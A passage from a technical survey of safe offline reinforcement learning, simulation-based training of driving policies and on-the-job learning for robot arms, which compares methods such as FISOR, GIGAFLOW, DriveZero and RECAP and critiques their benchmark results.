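where *C(τ)* is the record's total cost. With a budget of 10, a record that used only 3 gets 7 added at every step. It starts at 10 and ends at 7, and the model learns from it as an example of driving on a budget of 10. The actions stay the same. The method thus learns from all the safe records, at the price of losing any good recoveries in the discarded ones.

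Su and colleagues also prove that a policy trained in this way stays within its budget with a probability of at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta-\sigma H)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\right)$$

Here *H* is the length of the task, *C*ₘₐₓ the highest cost of a single step, σ the average error per step in the model's implicit cost prediction, and δ a safety margin. For a task of 1,000 steps with a budget of 10, a maximum cost of 1 per step, error-free predictions and a margin as large as the whole budget, the formula guarantees only that the policy stays within budget at least 5% of the time. The true figure may be far higher, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for long tasks with small budgets.

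### Safety in every state

Another family replaces the total cost with a condition on every state. FISOR, from 2024, takes it from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory. Let *h(s)* be positive in any state that breaks a safety rule and negative elsewhere. The hazard value of a state is

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t)$$

which is the worst moment ahead under the safest possible policy. If it is zero or less, some policy can avoid every violation from there on, and the state is feasible. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs about 33 metres to stop. If a stationary van blocks the road 40 metres ahead, the state is feasible. At 30 metres with no room on either side, it is infeasible, although nothing has happened yet. A cost budget would register the problem only through the expected cost of the coming crash.

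FISOR learns this hazard value from the log, using the same asymmetric loss as IQL to avoid evaluating actions outside the log. It then trains the policy to maximise reward in feasible states and minimise constraint violation in infeasible ones. Because only one objective applies in each state, FISOR doesn't need a penalty weight to balance them.

The definition assumes that a state and an action determine what happens next, but on a road the outcome also depends on chance. In Keswani and colleagues' version, *h* is −1 without a violation and 25 with one, and the hazard critic learns the average outcome of each logged action. Suppose that an action leads straight to a collision with probability *p*, and otherwise to lasting safety. At γ = 0.99 its hazard value is about 25.74*p* − 1, which stays below zero until *p* reaches 3.9%. A condition meant to rule out all violations therefore accepts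 actions with a collision risk below that level. For example, driving past a parked van at full speed still counts as feasible if a pedestrian steps out from behind it on one pass in fifty.

FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's division of states but changes how the policy learns. FISOR copies logged actions with exponential weights, as IQL does, and these weights magnify the critic's errors. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation equal to the temperature setting in the exponent, the variance of a weight is 1.7 times its squared mean, and at twice that standard deviation it is 54 times. FOCAL instead uses the TD3+BC type of objective that Park and colleagues found more effective, with whichever critic applies in the current state.

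When it acts, FOCAL generates a set of candidate actions (16 in one of the paper's experiments) and removes those with a positive hazard value. It then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, or the least hazardous candidate if all were removed. Near danger, it also draws the candidates from a narrower range. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, because it relies on the same fallible critic.

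Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, combine reward and safety in one value function by adding a number *z*, the return demanded from the current state. With ℓ(*x*) negative in forbidden states, they define

$$\hat V(x,z)=\sup_{\pi}\ \min\Big\{\text{return of }\pi-z,\ \ \min_{t}\gamma^t\ell(x_t)\Big\}$$

This value is zero or more only if some policy achieves the return *z* without entering a forbidden state. The highest such *z* is therefore the best return a safe policy can achieve. Suppose one route earns 10 but passes through a forbidden state, and another earns 6 and is safe. The value is positive at *z* = 5 and negative at *z* = 8, and repeatedly halving the search range finds the boundary at 6. Mathematicians call this the epigraph form of the problem.

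A network trained on limited data may learn to ignore *z* and base its output on safety alone, so EpiFlow adds a penalty to keep it sensitive to *z*. Across boat navigation, running and other simulated tasks, EpiFlow came close to zero violations with competitive rewards. Tayal and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to thin data near the safety boundary, where the network can overestimate safety. They also state that nobody has formally verified the method and that it assumes a world without chance events. When chance does affect outcomes, a log can't show the worst that might have followed an action, because it records only what happened.

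### Safety first, then reward

A third approach learns which actions are safe before optimising for reward. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present one such method, LSPC, in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They first train critics to estimate reward and cost. They then train a generative model to reproduce the logged actions, giving more weight to those with a low estimated cost. Its decoder turns a short code *z* and the current state into an action. Codes near the centre of their distribution should produce actions that are common in the log and low in cost, so a second network chooses the code with the highest estimated reward from this central region only.

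The limit is relative because an action's weight depends on how it compares with other actions that drivers took in the same state. If every driver in the log followed too closely at some junction, the model can at best reproduce the least dangerous of those choices.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks safety rules in a strict, or lexicographic, order and puts reward last. For example, it first reduces crashes, then reduces speeding among policies that keep crashes within their limit, and only then increases reward. On one simulated driving task, it met both limits whichever rule was ranked first. IQL trained on reward minus weighted penalties for crashes and speeding did not reach comparable safety with any crash weight from 10 to 5,000. This comparison somewhat favours LexiSafe, because the penalty weights were fixed rather than adjusted during training.

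LexiSafe still uses a multiplier to prevent the reward phase from undoing the safety phase. For a single cost, Yang and colleagues suggest estimating *Ĉ* from a random batch of the log. But that batch contains the logged drivers' costs, which equal the new policy's costs only if the policy behaves as those drivers did.

Yang and colleagues' bound on how far the cost can exceed the budget is also hard to use. It assumes that the log covers everything the considered policies might do, which they admit is difficult to check. The bound contains the factor 1/((1 − γ)²√*N*), where *N* is the number of logged transitions. At their discount factor of 0.995, bringing this factor down to just 1 takes 1.6 billion transitions, or about five years of non-stop driving at ten decisions a second. A large fleet could record that much, but the requirement also grows at least in proportion to the number of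 network parameters.

### How often the limits hold

Most of these papers use the same benchmark, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which provides logs with rewards and costs for 38 simulated tasks. Nine of the tasks use MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic. The others involve machines such as walkers, small vehicles and drones, and none involves a robot arm.

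DSRL counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is at or below the limit. It scales reward so that 0 is the lowest episode reward in the log and 1 is the highest. Keswani and colleagues set a strict cost limit of 5 per drive. The table gives their results on the nine driving tasks, where BCQ-Lag is BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost (limit = 1) |
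|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 of 9 | 0.40 | 3.21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 of 9 | 0.59 | 7.48 |
| CDT | 4 of 9 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| LSPC | 3 of 9 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| CPQ | 9 of 9 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| FISOR | 9 of 9 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 9 of 9 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FISOR earned almost as much reward as cloning at about a thirteenth of the safety cost, which is good evidence that reachability helps. FOCAL did no better than FISOR on these tasks, but it earned more reward on the other two groups. It was also much faster, taking 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR. A policy within the limit can still commit violations, and FOCAL's average of 0.70 amounts to 3.5 cost points per drive.

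Other papers report similar success. Su and colleagues' method met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks, with results averaged over three budgets. Chemingui and colleagues' method met a limit of 5 on all eight tasks in their main comparison, which involved simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots. CDT exceeded that limit on six of the tasks and FISOR on two.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. FISOR's two failures were on BallRun and DroneRun, where its costs were 1.28 and 2.52 times the limit. Keswani and colleagues ran FISOR on the same tasks with the same limit and obtained 0.00 and 0.55, both within the limit.

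Averages also hide differences between training runs. On DroneRun, O3SRL's cost averaged 0.68 of the limit over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. FOCAL's result on a navigation task, 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, likewise implies one run at about 1.9 times the limit. Both papers count these tasks as safe, but a developer might deploy the policy from the run that exceeded the limit.

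Rare disasters are even harder to detect. Both papers tested three trained policies for 20 episodes each. If a policy has a serious crash on 1% of its drives, as in the example above, there is a 55% chance that 60 drives will include no serious crash. Tayal and colleagues used a larger test, with 500 starting states for each environment and five training runs.

All of these results come from simulators, and Chemingui and colleagues leave real-world use to future work. The results show that a cost signal in the log can make a policy much safer than one cloned from the same log, in the simulator that produced the log. They don't establish how often a real car would break its limits.

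### Shields computed from a log

Shielding aims to set an explicit limit on the probability of disaster. A shield is a list of permitted actions for each state. An algorithm computes it from a model of the decision process, keeping only actions whose probability of leading to a forbidden state is below a threshold. The policy may then maximise reward using only these actions. Tayal and colleagues point out that shielding methods normally need live interaction, a model of the dynamics or a verified backup controller, none of which offline learning has. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, addresses the offline case.

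In general, an offline shield has to build its model by counting how often each next state followed each state and action in the log. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency and then assumes the most dangerous probabilities within those intervals. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the true risk can't exceed the calculated one. The guarantee therefore has a confidence level, such as 95%. It also assumes that the states include everything that affects the outcome, that the probabilities stay the same after deployment, and that the log contains enough examples of every permitted action.

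The last assumption alone rules out most driving problems. If an action never led to a crash in *n* independent examples, its crash probability is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 crash-free examples of that action in that state. A problem with 1,000 states and five actions in each would need 150 million examples, and more if all the intervals must hold at once. That is feasible for a robot on a small grid. For a car, a developer would first have to group situations into a manageable number of states. The guarantee would then depend on that grouping, since two situations in the same group might differ in a detail that causes a crash.

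### Objections and replies

Every method in this section needs a cost for each logged step, which ordinary driving records don't include. A program can calculate much of this afterwards from recorded speed, contact force or distance to other road users. The developer can also change the definition later and recalculate the costs without new driving. This helps with the tailgating problem from the previous section, since the program can assign a cost to short following distances. However, the costs cover only the dangers that somebody thought to define.

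Near-misses and crashes are also scarce in the logs that developers most want to use. If a log contains no violations, the cost critic learns to predict zero cost everywhere, and every policy appears to meet the safety limit. Tayal and colleagues note that offline data often underrepresents unsafe transitions, which makes it hard to infer whether the system can still stay safe from a given state. Developers can count milder events, such as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, which are far more common than crashes but may not track injuries closely. They can also add simulated crashes, as Noguchi and Yamamoto did, but this brings in any errors in the simulator. The DSRL logs contain both safe and unsafe behaviour, so a method's good scores on them are weak evidence that it would work on a log of careful drivers.

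A more basic problem is that a policy can meet a limit on the logged data and still exceed it after deployment, because the cost estimates describe the roads, weather and drivers that produced the log. Training with a stricter budget than the real one leaves room for new conditions that raise the cost modestly, but it doesn't help when the policy enters situations where the estimates themselves are wrong. Su and colleagues concede that highly unfamiliar states can violate the error bound on which their guarantee depends, and a hazard critic trained on the same log has the same weakness. Training has already ended by the time the policy meets such states, which is a strong reason to check actions during operation as well.

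## The case for training driving policies in simulation

A log records what happened after the driver's action, but not what would have happened after a different one. In the van example, nothing in the log could correct the critic's guess about swerving into the oncoming lane. In a simulator, where a crash uses only computing time, the policy can swerve, hit a simulated lorry and lose 10 points, and the next update lowers the critic's estimate of that action. The policy can also drift out of its lane and practise getting back, so it can learn from its own errors before it drives on a real road.

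This is online reinforcement learning with a simulator in place of the road. Most of the systems below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy drives in many simulated worlds at once, and a critic predicts the return from each state. The advantage *A* of an action is how much better things went than the critic predicted. PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\,|\,s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\,|\,s)}$$

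which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clipping removes any benefit from changing a probability by more than a factor of 1 ± ε in one round. After a few updates, PPO throws the drives away and collects new ones. On real roads that would be hopelessly wasteful.

### How a log becomes a world

Logs can still supply the maps, the starting positions and the traffic. The simplest method is replay, in which the simulator moves everyone except the policy's car along their recorded paths. The paths are real human behaviour, but if the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind drives into it. A road user who enters the recording late may also appear on top of the policy's car. *DriveZero* (2026), a system from the car maker Xiaomi EV, therefore adds such road users only while its car is within 5 metres and about 20° of the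 recorded position and heading.

Other simulators use traffic that reacts. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for a car's acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\Big(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\Big)$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the car in front, *s\** the desired gap, and *a* and δ are constants. If the gap shrinks to half the desired one, the last term is 4 and the car brakes at 3*a* or harder. IDM cars keep to their lanes and make room for any car that pulls in front. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, object that a policy trained in such traffic can learn to exploit its regularities. The problem also affects testing. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark of recorded city driving, found that an IDM planner got the highest closed-loop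 scores. It warned that the simulated traffic may have favoured this planner because the traffic followed a similar model.

A policy that drives from cameras also needs images from places the recording car never went. Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional model to the recorded images and renders it from new positions. NVIDIA uses such scenes in AlpaSim, its open-source simulator. The model has to fill in any surface the cameras never saw, such as the far side of a parked van. Its images are therefore probably least reliable when the car has strayed furthest from the recorded route, which is when the policy most needs practice. Rendering is also slow. In self-play training, copies of one policy drive among each other. *Pictura* (2026) observes that neither reconstruction nor game-engine graphics can run nearly as many worlds in parallel as self-play needs. Most large-scale training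 therefore leaves out images and gives the policy a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds.

### Waymo's mixture of imitation and reward

Waymo, which runs robotaxis, published an early large test of the idea. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second scenes with replayed traffic. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

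$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\,|\,s)\big]$$

BC-SAC combines reward and cloning in much the same way as TD3+BC, but its rewards come from the policy's own drives in the simulator. The reward penalises only coming within a metre of another road user or the edge of the road, so the policy has to learn everything else about good driving from the imitation term. In states unlike those in the log, that term gives little guidance, and the reward mostly determines what the policy learns.

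A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely another Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which policies trained on the hardest tenth collided or left the road. MGAIL is also trained in the simulator, but only to imitate human driving, while SAC is trained only on the reward. The hard scenes and the full test set come from different periods, so only figures within a column are comparable.

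| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Full test set | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the next best method. On the full test set, MGAIL did slightly better, though the margins of error overlap. Some of BC-SAC's safety may come from driving more slowly, since it covered less ground than either imitation method. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety. SAC, which learned from a simple reward alone, drove badly, swerving and accelerating abruptly.

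Replay also distorted the failure count. Lu and colleagues categorised 40 BC-SAC failures, of which 15 were collisions where another road user hit the policy's car because that car had left its recorded path. MGAIL had six such collisions among its 40 failures. Some real drivers would have braked, so BC-SAC's true advantage may be larger than the table shows, but replay can't show whether it is.

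### Self-play from scratch

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator from Apple that uses no recorded driving. GIGAFLOW creates each world by randomly stretching, shearing or mirroring one of eight synthetic maps. It places up to 150 agents on the roads and gives each a destination. A single network with six million parameters controls all of them, whether they are cars, lorries, cyclists or pedestrians.

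Each agent perceives the nearby road and the size, position and speed of nearby agents, but not their goals. Its reward is a weighted sum

$$r_i=\sum_k w_{i,k}\,r_{i,k}$$

with terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and moving smoothly. The simulator draws the weights at random for every agent and gives them to the network as an input. An agent that loses a lot for running a red light learns to stop, while one that loses little may drive through, and a few agents will even drive against the traffic. Since no agent can see another's weights, the policy has to cope with careful and reckless drivers alike. After training, a user picks a driving style by setting the weights.

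Most driving is uneventful, and in uneventful stretches the critic's predictions are nearly right, so the advantages are close to zero. GIGAFLOW therefore discards up to 80% of its samples and learns from the rest.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, it costs under $8,000. Some skills develop only after long training. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After a billion steps of training, the agents avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. They all got through reliably only after a hundred billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres.

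Without further training, the policy then beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks: nuPlan; Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings; and CARLA, which adds scripted hazards. CARLA was the most familiar of the three because the policy had trained on variants of its maps. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and blamed the policy for five, all in Waymax. About 42% of the Waymax collisions occurred because the scene began with two road users overlapping. The developers were judging their own policy, but they published videos of every case.

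They also report more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison is weak evidence about real roads because the simulated figure was measured in GIGAFLOW itself, with less noise than in training, and every other driver was a copy of the same policy set to put safety first.

Reproducing GIGAFLOW's results proved difficult. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt with PufferDrive, a public simulator, in preparation for deployment in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report success after a year of work by the car-parts supplier Valeo, the research group KE:SAI and New York University. OpenGigaflow runs the same training recipe on one GPU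 instead of eight, also using CARLA's maps and no recorded driving. Its developers say it matches GIGAFLOW's benchmark results, which others can check because the code and trained policies are public.

### From a simulated teacher to a camera-only planner

GIGAFLOW's policy can't drive a car by itself because it needs a list of road users as input, and cameras don't provide one. DriveZero addresses this by training two networks. The first, called the teacher, learns with PPO in simulated worlds that start from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes, with traffic that is either replayed or controlled by IDM. It receives exact positions and trains in 196,608 worlds at once on 96 GPUs for about 21 hours. The teacher doesn't use the human driver's actions as training examples, but its goals are future positions from the log.

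The teacher's reward at each step is

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{H}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big)$$

where *h* is a penalty for events such as collisions, *d* is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, *g* is a single bonus for reaching the goal, and *H* is 110, the number of steps in a drive. The six scores *q* lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, compliance with rules and comfort. Multiplying them prevents one virtue from paying for another. A car with five perfect scores and a zero would get 0.83 from an average, but it gets nothing from the product.

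The headline result is a mean score of 93.57 out of 100 on nuPlan, across three sets of scenes, each with replayed and with reactive traffic. The teacher network didn't earn all of this alone. At every decision, a search program takes the network's preferred action and 63 alternatives sampled from the same network, simulates each for five steps, and scores it by

$$S=\sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\gamma^{\ell}r_{\ell}+\gamma^{5}\,V(o_5)$$

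where *V* is the critic's estimate of everything after the fifth step. If the simulated drive ends in a crash, the sum stops there. The program switches to an alternative only if it scores at least 0.03 more than the preferred action. Without the search, the same network averages 93.01. The search helped most with replayed traffic, and on the hard scenes with reactive traffic it made no difference (89.15 against 89.18). Both averages also depend on exact positions, so neither is the score of the camera planner.

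DriveZero also compares the teacher network with a replay of the human driver's path, and the teacher scored higher in all six settings. The comparison is reasonable when the other traffic is also replayed, and there the teacher led by 0.5 to 4 points. When the traffic is reactive, the replayed human still can't respond to anyone, so the much larger gaps in those settings show little about human driving.

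The second network, the student, learns to plan from four cameras. For each logged frame, the teacher works out a trajectory from the exact positions. The student looks at the images from the same frame and proposes 64 trajectories τ̂, and training moves the closest one towards the teacher's trajectory τ:

$$\mathcal{L}=\min_{m}\ \mathrm{dist}(\hat\tau_m,\tau)$$

A separate part of the student learns to choose among the proposals. The student scored 94.8 on the NAVSIM benchmark, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 after training on additional simulated scenes.

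The benefit seems to come from training on goals that the human driver did not choose. Smaller students that copied the teacher scored 93.61, slightly below the 93.92 of those that copied human drivers. The score rose to 94.41 only when the teacher also drove each scene towards these other goals. This fits the original argument for simulation, since driving logs record only what the driver did.

But DriveZero's student never drives in a simulator during training. It clones the teacher on logged images, so it faces the same shift in states as soon as it drives. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with reconstructed camera views, its driving score was 39.4 out of 100. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes from outside the recorded distribution raised the score to 46.6, but the car still completed only 54.5% of the route on average. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) proposes letting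 the camera student drive in simplified graphics while a teacher labels the states it reaches, as in DAgger. That system scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, no better than DriveZero, though the two differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of this practice.

NVIDIA's AlpaGym trains the camera policy itself in closed loop. It starts from a vision-language-action model trained on logs, lets it drive in AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes, and updates it with the resulting rewards. NVIDIA's example reward adds a point for progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road, and a small amount for distance from the recorded path. The model has 10 billion parameters and needs at least two GPUs, while GIGAFLOW's policy has six million parameters, so AlpaGym's model will get far less practice for the same money. A policy can also do well in AlpaSim without closed-loop training. In KE:SAI's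 *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a much smaller policy trained only by imitation outscored two of NVIDIA's models there.

### Exploiting the simulator

A serious objection to simulation is that reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward, so if an error in the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre look safe, the policy is likely to learn it. For example, if simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the policy is never penalised for cutting in. This is the same problem as the overestimated swerve, except that the error is now in the simulated world. More practice there can't correct it, because every attempt gives the same wrong result.

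Distelzweig and colleagues tested for this in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. A self-play policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, but 48.5 among cars controlled by SMART, a model that imitates human drivers. They conclude that the policy had overfitted to its training opponents. That is probably part of the explanation, but an untrained planner, IDM, also dropped from 20.5 to 15.7, so SMART's traffic may be harder for some planners. In these busy scenes, the self-play policy still beat IDM, SMART and a stronger rule-based planner in every kind of traffic they tried, but in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the stronger rule-based planner beat it in every kind of traffic.

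GIGAFLOW's random reward weights partly address this problem by exposing the policy to many driving styles. The policy in this test had trained with a single fixed reward, so GIGAFLOW's policy may not share its weakness. But variety alone doesn't make simulated drivers behave like people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. For example, copies of one policy could settle on a rule unfamiliar to human drivers for who goes first through a narrow gap. SPACeR rewards driving that is likely under a model trained on human driving logs. This makes training partly dependent on logs again, including any bad habits they contain.

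Such failures are hard to detect with benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their policy as driving among recorded human drivers, but in nuPlan and Waymax, versions of IDM control the other cars, and a replayed human can't negotiate. *SHRED* (2026) identifies another weakness in GIGAFLOW, which uses the same equations of motion for pedestrians and cyclists as for cars, so a simulated pedestrian can't step sideways off a kerb. SHRED gives each type its own equations. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises the synthetic maps as well and trains on the geometry of real maps.

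Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that their work stayed in simulation and largely left out perception, and that they can't make claims about the physical world until they transfer it to real vehicles. Xiaomi has since taken a step toward such a transfer by running the DriveZero teacher, not the camera student, on a small fleet. The teacher took its inputs from the cars' own detection, mapping and navigation software. For this version, Xiaomi trained on its own logs and let the policy control some of the other cars in the simulator, because replayed and rule-based traffic does not respond as real drivers do. It also mixed in imperfect outputs from the cars' perception software and randomly varied the simulator's conditions so that the policy could not rely on any one set of them.

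The car drove itself in dense urban traffic, which shows that a policy trained this way can work outside a simulator. Xiaomi's account of the deployment does not give the distance driven or the number of times a person had to take over, so readers can't tell how often the policy fails there.

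## The case for letting robots keep learning at work

A robot arm can often practise on the real task instead of in a simulator. Supporters of this approach accept that recorded data gives a robot a good start and makes it succeed often, but they argue that it becomes reliable only by practising and learning from its own mistakes. *π*0.6* (2025), an article by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says that demonstrations readily produce a robot that succeeds at a task half the time, but hardly ever one that succeeds every time.

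Robots need to keep learning at work because small errors lead them into situations that no demonstrator reached. The robot's own attempts cover these situations, but copying them would teach it to repeat its errors, so training needs a way to identify which actions were good. An operator can take over by remote control and show how to recover, much as the expert does in DAgger. This works for obvious blunders but helps less with hesitation and small delays, because the operator must notice the problem in time and then do better than the robot. *RL-100* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) adds that remote control has delays of its own and encourages slow, cautious movements.

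For the finer details of a task, Physical Intelligence relies on the outcome of each attempt. It is hard to work out which action caused the outcome, a problem called credit assignment. An espresso robot may pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and fail only later, when the portafilter won't fit into the machine. The training method has to attribute that failure to the grasp.

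### RECAP, step by step

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the company's method, RECAP. Their co-author Sergey Levine was also first author of the tutorial that made the case for learning from logs. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Here it outputs 50 joint positions a second for two arms. Before any practice, it trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the specific task.

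After each attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure. A program turns the label into rewards: −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. In a successful attempt, the return from any step is therefore roughly minus the number of steps remaining.

A value function, a separate and smaller network, learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction. It divides the range of possible returns into 201 bins and gives each bin a probability. Training minimises

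$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{o_t\in\tau}\mathrm{CE}\big(R^B_t(\tau),\ p_\phi(V\,|\,o_t,\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where *R^B* is the bin that contains the actual return from step *t* onwards, ℓ is the instruction, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gave that bin a high probability. Averaging over the bins gives a single estimate, *V*.

The targets are returns that robots and demonstrators actually got. They don't include a maximum over untried actions, so the inflated value of an action like the swerve can't spread to earlier steps. However, *V* measures the average return of the people and policies in the log from similar situations, which may be far below what the best policy could achieve.

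The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with the prediction one second later:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+49}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value function predicts 3,000 more steps, or a minute of work, and a second later predicts 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot is now one second ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the cup in that second and the prediction rises to 3,400 steps, the advantage is −450, even though the attempt may still succeed.

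An action gets a positive flag *I* if its advantage exceeds a threshold ε. For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's practice counts as positive. The policy reads the flag as a short piece of text and trains on all the data, good and bad:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\,|\,o,\ell)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\,|\,I,o,\ell)\big],\qquad I=\mathbb{1}[A>\epsilon]$$

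At work, the robot always receives the positive flag, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. Human corrections get a positive flag whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts' corrections are always good.

Bad attempts therefore remain useful as examples of what a negative flag means. Weighted cloning, which Park and colleagues had found wasteful, makes little use of them. When Amin and colleagues used it to train a policy on the same laundry data, they got a much slower policy than they did with RECAP. PPO, which they had to restrict to very small updates to keep it stable, also performed much worse than RECAP.

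Each round of RECAP is offline training. The robots work with a fixed policy and add their attempts to the log, and then the value function and the policy are retrained on everything collected for the task. Both restart from the pre-trained networks each time, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift over several rounds. Unlike a fixed log, this one keeps gaining data from the robot's own policy, so its coverage grows in the situations the robot actually encounters.

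### What practice added

The table shows how much practice each task took and how the result compares with the policy trained before practice. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Eleven types of laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
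| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

Practice improved speed as well as reliability. The starting policy already folded most T-shirts and shorts successfully, and practice without any corrections still raised throughput by half. With boxes, throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. The two rounds would have taken 320 robot-hours if every box attempt had lasted the full ten minutes allowed.

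Amin and colleagues credit the 97% in the last row to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for that experiment. For espresso, Physical Intelligence claims in its article that practice more than doubled the success rate, but in the paper, failures fell by about half and the final success rate was above 90%. Those figures imply a starting success rate of roughly 80% or higher, which couldn't have doubled, so the two accounts probably measure improvement from different starting policies.

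Lei and colleagues separate the stages of learning more clearly. Their system, RL-100, trains one policy per task, on eight tasks that include pouring, bowling and folding boxes. Each policy first learns by imitating demonstrations, then through rounds of offline reinforcement learning with an IQL critic, and finally trains online with PPO. Average success rose from 67.8% after imitation to 91.8% after the offline rounds and 100% after the online stage. Across all tasks, the demonstrations took 12.5 hours, the attempts for the offline rounds 45.3 hours and the online attempts 39.5 hours.

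Between offline rounds, however, the robot worked with its improved policy and added the attempts to the log. The 24-point gain to 91.8% therefore also depended on practice, and doesn't show what a fixed log can do. The online stage took nearly as many hours to add the last eight points, so Lei and colleagues recommend doing most of the learning in offline rounds and keeping online practice for the rare failures that remain.

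Most of the policies had 50 test attempts, and even 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The longest series, 250 towels folded without a failure, lowers that limit to 1.2%. At that rate, an arm folding one towel a minute would fail about six times in an eight-hour shift.

### Learning as a fleet

A fleet can collect in an afternoon data that would take one arm weeks. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 two-armed robots one shared policy and updated it while the robots worked. Four of the robots' eight tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four, which included brewing tea and packing shoes, usually took three to five minutes each.

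The policy first trained offline on 652.5 hours of data. About half of the data was demonstrations, and the rest came from earlier policies and from operators who deliberately explored ways of failing. After this training, it scored 88% on average. Four hours of work by the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours, raised the average to 95%. Scores on groceries rose only from 97% to 99%, while scores on the long tasks rose from 79% to 91%.

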